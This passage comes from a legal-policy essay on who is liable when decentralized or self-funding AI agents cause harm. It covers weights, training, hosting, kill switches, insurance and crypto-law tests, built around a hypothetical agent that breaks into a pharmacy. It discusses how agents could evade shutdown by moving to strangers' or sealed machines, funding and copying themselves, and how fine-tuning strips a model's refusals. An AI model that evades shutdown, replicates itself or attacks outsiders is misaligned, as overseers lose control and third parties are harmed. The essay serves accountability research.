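In their 2026 paper, Hu and Rong use INTELLECT-2, Covenant-72B and Spore.fun as evidence for a broader argument. They divide an AI system into six layers and describe how control can weaken at each:

| Layer | Easier to govern | Harder to govern |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A lab keeps them private | Anyone can copy and alter them |
| Training | One company's cluster | Many contributors, or a single home computer |
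| Computing | A known cloud company | A marketplace of strangers' machines, possibly sealed |
| Harness | The company sets it | Anyone can edit it, or the agent edits it |
| Identity | A named operator | No traceable operator |
| Ownership | One person or company can override the system | Nobody can |

Hu and Rong say that a rule addressed to people works only if the authorities can identify someone, detect a violation and claim jurisdiction, and if changing that person's behavior also changes the system. Each kind of decentralization weakens at least one of these conditions. They argue that governance can fail even when no layer is fully decentralized, because partial weaknesses compound. For example, an investigator might trace the weights to a lab, only to find that a stranger has retrained them, another has edited the harness, and the machine's owner can't see what it is running.

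That describes the difficulty of an investigation well, but it is less convincing about stopping a system. An agent needs weights, computing and money, so losing any one can stop it. The weaknesses compound only if the agent, or someone helping it, can replace whatever the authorities take away. Hu and Rong answer that an agent on an ordinary cloud server can move to strangers' machines when pressure grows. Whether it can move in time depends on how quickly the cloud company acts and whether copies of the agent's memory and keys exist elsewhere.

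Their main example is also weaker than they suggest. They state in the 2026 paper that even Spore.fun's original deployers can't terminate its agents, but their own 2025 study, which the paper relies on, reports that the developers had a kill switch. The study is the better evidence because it draws on interviews with the people who built the system.

### The people who remain

Each of the three systems depended on identifiable people and companies, though their power varied:

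| Group | Spore.fun | INTELLECT-2 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | Tong's team could patch or end agents | Prime Intellect ran the central cluster | Covenant AI chose the data and settings |
| Token holders | Funded agents and voted on traits | No comparable role | Gave Bittensor's rewards their value |
| Chip makers | Made the sealed chips | Made the graphics chips | Nvidia made the B200s |
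| Computing suppliers | Rented out machines through Phala | Contributors generated answers | Contributors trained copies |
| Exchanges | Let people trade the agents' coins | No comparable role | Let contributors sell their rewards |
| Website hosts | X carried the agents' posts | Hugging Face distributes the weights | Cloudflare stored the updates; Hugging Face distributes the weights |

Being able to stop a system doesn't by itself make someone liable for the harm it does. A chip maker that sold thousands of identical chips hasn't acted carelessly toward the victim of one agent that runs on them. The people who launched the system are the strongest candidates for liability, because they decided to start it and chose its safeguards. Token holders who vote on an agent's instructions and share its profits might face the kind of partnership claim that DAO voters have faced.

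A launcher could also give up the kill switch, leaving itself unable to stop the agent. A court could still ask whether that decision was careless, as it could with a lab that publishes its weights. A person injured by the agent would have a stronger negligence claim than someone who lost money on the agent's coin.

### How capable and how common these systems are

Covenant-72B is an achievement in distributed training, but not a leading model. On MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, it scored 67.1 percent before its final training, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a model from 2023. The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* said people would have been pleased to have such a model in 2023 or 2024, but that it might be "a bit old fashioned in 2026". The unextractable design exists only in small experiments.

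Self-funding agents can run the best open-weight model that fits on the computers they rent, whether or not it was crowd-trained. They are also easy to equip. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) lists free software, including a kit from the exchange Coinbase, that lets agents manage wallets and create smart contracts. Hu and Rong's 2025 study mentions thousands of ElizaOS agents on one marketplace.

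Someone can still stop most of these agents. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a wallet makes an agent neither more intelligent nor harder to shut down, since an administrator can still switch off its server. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), to persist without help an agent would have to earn more than it spends, save enough to rent another server, and install a copy of itself there. The paper calls this "an emerging possibility rather than a purely speculative concept". That seems fair, since each step is feasible separately, but Spore.fun's short-lived descendants suggest that earning a steady income is hard.

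For now, an agent on a network no one can switch off usually has an operator who has been careless or is hiding. The extreme case, an agent that copies itself to many machines, is still worth planning for, because once it had spread there would be little time to design a response.

### A company for the agent

Hu and Rong discuss a 2026 proposal by Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein for an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that humans would own and AI agents would run. Because software can copy, split and merge itself, a victim may not know which agent to blame. The victim could sue the A-corp without identifying which copy of the software had acted.

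This would close the accountability gap for agents that belonged to such a company. Hu and Rong object that it wouldn't close the incapacitation gap, because punishing the owners doesn't stop software on machines they don't control. That is correct, but a court could seize the company's money, and an agent with no other funds would eventually be unable to pay for computing.

The company would pay the victim from its own assets. If its owners had limited liability, an operator could put a risky agent in a company with $100 in the bank. To be much use to the pharmacy's customer, the proposal would need to require a minimum level of capital or insurance. Operators would also need a reason to join, which banks and computing suppliers could provide by refusing to deal with agents that had no company.

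### Limits built into protocols

Hu and Rong prefer to build constraints into the protocols, or shared technical rules, that agents use. They compare this to a barrier in the middle of a road, which works whether or not a driver knows the law. They discuss two draft standards for Ethereum. ERC-8004 would create public registries of agents' identities, reputations and test results, and an unregistered agent could not build a reputation there. Under ERC-8183, a smart contract would hold the payment for a job until an evaluator confirmed the work. The contract could also reject a job if the agent's reputation was too low.

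The first standard narrows the accountability gap less than it seems to, because it identifies an agent by its registry entry and doesn't require a human's name. The customer could learn which agent caused the harm and still have nobody to sue. The second standard can narrow the incapacitation gap by cutting off income from dishonest work, but it applies only to agents that use the protocol, and the pharmacy agent didn't need anyone's approval to break in.

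Neither standard would provide compensation to an injured stranger. A protocol could require each agent to lock up a deposit, like the ones INTELLECT-2's contributors could lose for submitting bad work. Code can check whether a contributor used the right model, but not whether a damaged prescription record put someone in hospital, so a court or arbitrator would need the power to release the deposit.

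Hu and Rong acknowledge that the designers of such rules could gain a great deal of power without being elected. They ask for rules that people can understand, challenge and revise, and that no small group can control. The quarrel over Bittensor suggests that it is difficult to keep a small group from taking control. Hu and Rong also accept that the law can still reach the people who build the infrastructure. Rules addressed to people therefore don't fail altogether, but they have to apply to different people.

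### Duties on hosts and payment services

A law could require computing suppliers to know who their customers are, keep a way to suspend them, and act promptly on a court order or a credible report of harm. Suppliers can still suspend customers who use sealed computing, because it stops the machine's owner from reading or changing the program but not from turning the machine off. The law could also require a marketplace such as Phala to stop sending an agent's work to other suppliers.

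Payment services have similar power. Nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet, but the issuers of the largest stablecoins can freeze the coins at a particular address, and exchanges can refuse to convert an agent's money. An agent that held only ether would avoid the freeze but would still need suppliers willing to accept ether.

These duties mainly narrow the incapacitation gap, and their effect would depend on how many businesses obeyed, as with the sanctions on Tornado Cash. Identity checks would also help a victim find the operator, but they would reduce privacy. A supplier facing heavy penalties might shut down lawful agents on weak evidence.

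A supplier would pay the victim only if it had failed in its duty, for instance by ignoring an order to suspend the agent. That limit seems fair, because making every host pay for all the harm its customers do would turn it into their insurer without letting it inspect what they run.

### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

Governments could instead require insurance before anyone launched an agent with its own money or the ability to copy itself. Most countries already require car owners to insure against the injuries they cause. An insurer would pay the victim and charge the launcher according to the risk. It might charge less for an agent that kept a reliable kill switch, which would give the launcher a reason to keep control. But insurers have little experience pricing these risks, and a flaw shared by thousands of agents could produce thousands of claims at once.

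An identifiable person has to buy insurance, so insurance alone can't help the victim of an anonymous or abandoned agent. Many countries have a fund that compensates people injured by uninsured or untraceable drivers, financed by a charge on insured drivers. A similar fund for AI could charge computing suppliers, model companies and insured operators. Both insurance and a fund can compensate victims, though neither closes the incapacitation gap and a fund doesn't identify who was at fault.

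Suppose computing suppliers earned $500 million a year from renting machines to agents, and the fund took 1 percent. That $5 million would cover 55 people who were each left $90,000 short, like the pharmacy's customer in the earlier California example. It would not cover a failure that injured thousands. Careful operators would also pay for harm done by careless and malicious ones, so the fund should be able to recover its money from the operator who caused the harm if that operator is later found.

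## What the cases share, and which tests carry over to AI

To recover its money, a compensation fund has to show who was responsible for the harm, just as the injured customer would in court. Judges and lawmakers have used at least seven tests to decide who is responsible in the crypto and AI cases. The tests often produce different results for the same party, because each governs a different duty and applies at a different time.

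| Test | Main examples | Duty it switches on or off | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to change or stop the system now | Ooki DAO; SB 1047's shutdown rule | On, while the power lasts: pausing, repairing or shutting down the system | At present |
| Unfinished promises | The SEC's 2026 interpretation | Off, once the issuer has kept or abandoned its promises: informing investors | From the sale until the promises end |
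| Share of votes or ownership | The House's CLARITY Act | Off, below 20 percent and if other conditions hold: regular reports to the SEC | When someone certifies the network |
| Joint governance for profit | *Sarcuni*; *Samuels* | On: paying the group's debts | While members run the business |
| Knowledge of misuse | Storm; Pertsev | On: criminal liability for running a service that criminals use | After the developer learns of the misuse |
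| Foreseeability at release | Negligence law; SB 1047 | On: taking care before release, and compensating people hurt by carelessness | Before release |
| Size of the modification | The EU's one-third threshold; SB 1047 | On, for the modifier: a developer's duties | When the modifier finishes |

Storm's case involves both knowledge and control. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey edited by Giulia Fanti and Ari Juels, the argument against him depends on his maintaining a service, not on his having written contracts that nobody could change.

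### The pharmacy case in three versions

In the simplest version of the pharmacy case, an intruder downloads the lab's original model, claims to be testing their own network, and uses the program the model writes to attack the pharmacy. Nobody retrains the model, and no agent is involved. In the derivative version, the intruder uses the modifier's retrained copy, which writes the program even when the intruder gives no excuse. In the agent version, which is the original story, the operator's agent chooses the pharmacy as a target on its own.

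| Who is responsible under each test? | Original model | Fine-tuned derivative | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop it now | Intruder | Intruder | Operator; hosting company |
| Knowledge of misuse | Intruder | Intruder; perhaps the modifier | Perhaps the modifier and the operator |
| Foreseeability at release | Lab, if it was careless to publish this model | Lab, on the same condition; modifier | Lab, on the same condition; modifier; operator; perhaps the volunteer |
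| Size of the modification, by computing power | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Size of the modification, by added danger | Nobody | Modifier | Modifier |
| Unfinished promises, share of votes, joint governance | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The tests in the last row fail. The lab sold no investment, and the model has no voters. Frost Brown Todd's *Not So Fast Holdings in Commodity Futures Trading Commision v. Ooki DAO* (2024) lists mutual consent among the elements of an association under California law, but the lab and the modifier have never exchanged a message.

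The lab can't stop other people's copies in any version, so its responsibility depends on what it could foresee. With the original model, the customer can argue that a simple lie got past the lab's safeguards. The derivative had no safeguards left, so the customer has to argue that the lab shouldn't have published a model that would be so dangerous without them. In the agent version, it also matters whether the lab tested what the model could do with a command line.

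Modifiers don't always need open weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that researchers used fine-tuning to attack the safeguards of both Meta's open Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. If the modifier had used such a service, the lab could have inspected the training examples and withdrawn the result, so the lab would be responsible under the control test too.

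The modifier used too little computing power to meet a threshold based on it, but could meet one based on danger. Williams and colleagues note that someone who has a model's weights may be better able to find and reduce the risks of their own changes than someone who fine-tunes through a company's service. The modifier might also meet the Dutch court's standard of knowledge, which Pertsev met by accepting a significant chance that criminal money was entering his program. A person who trains a model to write software for breaking into computers and gives it to strangers has probably accepted a similar chance that criminals will use it.

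The volunteer has the weakest connection to the harm, since thousands of people might use the same harness for ordinary work. That connection could be stronger if every copy of the harness automatically installs updates from the volunteer's website, because the volunteer can then change how other people's agents behave, for instance by making them ask before running a dangerous command. That power resembles an administrator key, even if the volunteer has never seen it that way.

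In the agent version, the control and foreseeability tests both point to the operator, which is the clearest agreement among the tests. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) reports that Singapore's January 2026 guidance on agents similarly keeps organizations legally accountable for what their agents do. The knowledge test points to the operator less clearly, because the operator asked for lawful rewards and didn't know about the pharmacy.

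The operator's accountability would be harder to judge if the agent had rented another server and started a second agent, which then broke in. Fanti, Juels and their co-authors ask who the operator is when an agent funds and runs services itself. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) lists how liability passes from user to agent to sub-agent as an open problem. The simplest solution is to treat the second agent as a consequence of launching the first, at least if the operator gave the first agent money and let it rent computers.

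The hosting company can stop the agent but didn't launch it, so it should have to act on a warning but shouldn't have to pay for harm it had no reason to expect.

If the operator had moved the agent to sealed machines and given up the keys, the decision to launch it would still have been a basis for liability. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes responsibility as spread among model providers, chip makers, computing networks and token holders, none of whom can see inside the sealed machine or stop the agent. This slightly understates their control, since a supplier can still switch off its own computer, and a large group can sometimes act together. The paper notes that in 2016 Ethereum's participants halted a contract belonging to The DAO by changing the rules of the whole network, over some members' objections. But no member could have stopped the contract alone, so that kind of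 collective power is a poorer basis for liability than the operator's decision to launch the agent.

### The case against borrowing from crypto law

In August 2026 Storm contrasted his own prosecution with the treatment of Google and OpenAI, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Tornado Cash Co-Founder Roman Storm Challenges Google and OpenAI*. The article presents the issue as whether toolmakers, or only the criminals, should be responsible when criminals abuse a technology that also has good uses. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can suspend a user, while Storm couldn't block a deposit, so an open-weight model is a closer match for the Tornado Cash pools.

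Even that match is poor if the rule comes from securities law. Hinman would have ended an issuer's duty to inform investors once it no longer ran the network, because its private knowledge would then pose less risk to them. Publishing a model's weights increases the danger. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer can no longer monitor or withdraw downloaded copies. A decentralization test would therefore excuse the lab just as the risk to the pharmacy's customer increased.

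Such a test would also reward labs for giving up control. Suppose a lab can host a model, spend $2 million on monitoring and expect to pay $4 million for the harm that misuse still causes. If it publishes the weights instead, it can't monitor anyone, and the expected harm rises to $10 million.

| | Hosting the model | Publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | $2 million | None |
| Expected harm to outsiders | $4 million | $10 million |
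| Total cost to everyone | $6 million | $10 million |
| Lab's cost if giving up control excuses it | $6 million | Nothing |
| Lab's cost if it must pay for the harm either way | $6 million | $10 million |

If giving up control excuses the lab, the lab saves $6 million by choosing the option that costs everyone else more. Publishing could still be the right choice if openness were worth more than $4 million to researchers and other users. A court should therefore weigh those benefits, as negligence law allows, before it calls the release careless.

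The founders of bZeroX responded to this incentive when they gave their keys to a DAO in the hope of escaping regulators. *The Agent Economy* (2026), by contrast, warns that a creator or operator who bears full liability for an agent will keep it under tight control. The paper counts this as a drawback because it limits what agents can do, but tight control would benefit the pharmacy's customer.

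### The case for borrowing from crypto law

Nobody can carry out a duty to repair or recall something that is out of their reach. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) cites an argument by the scholars Fraser and Suzor that accountability is coherent only if the responsible party knows about the risk and can control it at the same time. This condition is sensible for continuing duties but would be too generous for all responsibility, because a lab could escape responsibility by avoiding learning about a risk until after it had published the weights.

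Ordinary product law already limits a seller's duties after a sale in this way. Bexis (2024), writing on a blog by lawyers who defend drug and device companies, says American common law doesn't require a manufacturer to recall a product unless the government orders it to. The duty to warn past customers is broader, but it also depends on what the seller can do.

In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire considered a man who was seriously injured when he fell from the back of a golf car at a racetrack. The manufacturer had put a warning on the dashboard, where a person riding on the back wouldn't see it. The court allowed the claim that the manufacturer should have sent a better warning after the sale, and listed four conditions from the Restatement:

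- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
- The seller can identify the people who need the warning, and can assume they don't know about the risk.
- The warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The manufacturer knew which dealer owned the golf car. A lab that has published weights usually doesn't know who has them, so it may not meet the second condition. It could still post a notice on the model's download page, which takes almost no effort and would reach a hospital that checks for updates. So losing control of a model can reduce a lab's duty to warn without ending it.

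Judges and regulators have also learned from crypto cases to look past claims that nobody is in charge. Applying the SEC's test of operational, economic and voting control to AI would mean finding out who runs the servers, who receives the income and who can approve changes. Spore.fun's developers would count as having operational control because they had a kill switch, and so would Prime Intellect during the training of INTELLECT-2, because it ran the central cluster. So would a company that called its agents "autonomous" while sending them new instructions every night.

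Financial regulators also regulated businesses when they couldn't regulate the network itself. Fanti, Juels and their co-authors explain that US Treasury guidance from 2013 treated the exchangers and administrators of virtual currency as money transmitters, but not its ordinary users. *Responsibility follows control*, by the founder of Drupal, proposes a similar approach for AI that places obligations wherever somebody still has control. Model-sharing websites, for example, would have to show where a model came from and check that its files were intact. He compares this to drunk driving, where the law regulates the driver but many states also hold a bar liable for serving someone visibly drunk.

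That approach requires an operator. The survey acknowledges that if no human directs an agent's transactions, it is unclear to whom rules aimed at operators would apply.

### Separating the release from later duties

The arguments on both sides are compatible if losing control ends a party's continuing duties but not its responsibility for the decision to release. A court would identify when the party could last have prevented the harm and judge what it did up to then. After that, the party would be required to do only what it still could.

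| Party | Decision it would still have to answer for | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Publishing the model | Warn users, publish a corrected version and stop offering the dangerous one |
| Modifier | Removing the refusals and posting the result | The same, for the derivative |
| Volunteer | Publishing the harness | Warn users and, if the harness updates itself, repair it |
| Operator | Launching the agent with these instructions and tools | Supervise the agent and stop it, until that becomes impossible |
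| Hosting company | Renting out the computers, which is rarely careless | Suspend the agent after an order or credible warning |

No court has applied this rule to an open-weight model, but parts of it already exist. Under the SEC's interpretation, an issuer's duties to investors can end while its liability for an illegal sale or a misleading statement continues. The European Union's revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), requires courts judging whether a product was defective to consider when it went on the market or, if the manufacturer kept control for longer, when that control ended. Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the harm also doesn't reduce what the manufacturer of a defective product owes the victim.

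A release continues for as long as the lab lets people download the model. Suppose a lab learned three months after publication that a similar model was far more dangerous than its tests had suggested. It couldn't recall the existing copies, but leaving the file on its own page would be a new decision each day, made with knowledge it didn't have at the start. This resembles the prosecutors' case against Storm, which concerned what he kept running after he learned about the thefts. Removing the file might achieve little if other websites had copies, so a victim would still have to show that removal would have made a difference.

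### Hindsight

A jury that has just heard about a break-in may think anybody could have foreseen it. Yao warns that if nobody can foresee how an AI system will cause harm, foreseeability can become a legal fiction that courts apply after the fact. One reply, which Yao takes from the scholar Anat Lior, is that courts should require a developer to foresee the general kind of failure but not the particular accident.

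How generally the predicted harm is described then decides the case. "Someone will misuse this model" is true of every capable model, so a court that required only that prediction would make every lab liable. No lab could predict that an agent would overwrite a particular pharmacy's records. A useful middle level is that somebody will probably remove the model's refusals and use it to break into businesses. Even this helps only to show that the lab owed some care. Yao points out that it doesn't settle how to divide the blame between the lab and everyone who came later.

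Records from before the release would help a jury judge what a lab should have foreseen, rather than rely on hindsight. Suppose a lab finds in January 2027 that its model, with the refusals removed, completes 5 percent of a set of realistic break-ins. Eighteen months later, a new harness raises this to 60 percent. The jury should ask whether earlier models had improved so much after release that the lab should have expected a similar gain, even if it didn't predict that particular harness.

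Under the European directive, a manufacturer isn't liable if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when the product went on the market or while the manufacturer controlled it. Claims also normally expire after 10 years, which partly answers the complaint of Pertsev's lawyer that a developer might be responsible "in eternity". But the knowledge defense favors giving up control, because a lab that has published its model's weights can rely more easily on what people knew when it released them, while a lab that hosts its model has to keep up with new discoveries about its dangers.

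### Many small contributors

The rule is harder to apply when nobody made a large decision. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* cites work by Tomašev and colleagues on the "problem of many hands", in which responsibility spreads over so many choices in a network of agents that nobody can trace it to one party. The same problem can arise when many people modify one model. If ten hobbyists in turn each raise a model's success rate at break-ins by five percentage points, the rate goes from 5 percent to 55 percent, although no single hobbyist made a large change.

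Courts could hold the publisher of each version responsible for all of it, as the directive does with a manufacturer that builds someone else's component into its product. The tenth hobbyist would then have to consider what the finished model could do, not just the last five points. This is fair to a company, which can test what it publishes, but harsh on an amateur. The directive doesn't apply to amateurs who share free software outside a business.

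The directive also lets a manufacturer agree by contract not to recover its losses from a very small or small company that supplied defective software. This protects the supplier, but the manufacturer still has to pay the victim in full.

When a group trains and releases a model together, accountability should depend on who decided to release it. The company that chose Covenant-72B's data and published its weights made that decision, so contributors who only supplied computing power shouldn't have to answer for it. If 10,000 equal token holders had voted on the release, they might all be partners, as in the DAO cases. Each holder's equal share of the pharmacy customer's $140,000 loss would be $14, but nobody would sue 10,000 people for $14 each. The customer would do better to sue the group and collect from its treasury, if it had one.

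### Releases from abroad

If victims can't collect from foreign labs, domestic labs may pay for most careless releases. *The Open-Weight Paradox* places liability for a modified model mainly on those who deploy it, and on platforms that host deployments nobody has vouched for. Deployers and platforms are more likely than a foreign lab to have assets that a court can reach.

The European directive takes a similar approach to foreign manufacturers. The victim can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU. If there is neither, the victim can claim from a company that handles the goods, for example by storing and shipping them. This list of parties was designed for physical goods. If a person in Milan downloads free model weights directly from a lab in China, there may be no importer, and nobody stores or ships anything. There may be no authorized representative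 either, because the AI Act exempts many open-source providers from its own requirement to appoint one.

The website that hosts the file might be liable instead. Under the directive, a distributor can become liable if the victim asks it to name either a responsible company in the EU or the distributor that supplied it, and it can't do so within a month. Courts haven't yet decided whether model-sharing websites count as distributors. If they do, they would have a strong reason to refuse even harmless models from labs with no European presence.

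*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, proposes a simpler rule that whoever runs a model is responsible for what it does, wherever it came from. If Google ran the Chinese model Kimi on its own hardware, Google would be liable. The operator in the pharmacy case would be liable even if no one could prove carelessness, though the customer would still have to find the operator. The post would extend the rule to criminal liability, which goes too far for someone who took every reasonable precaution. The rule is more attractive for compensation, because an American company would bear the same liability for a Chinese model as for an American one, and would have a reason to pick the safer one.
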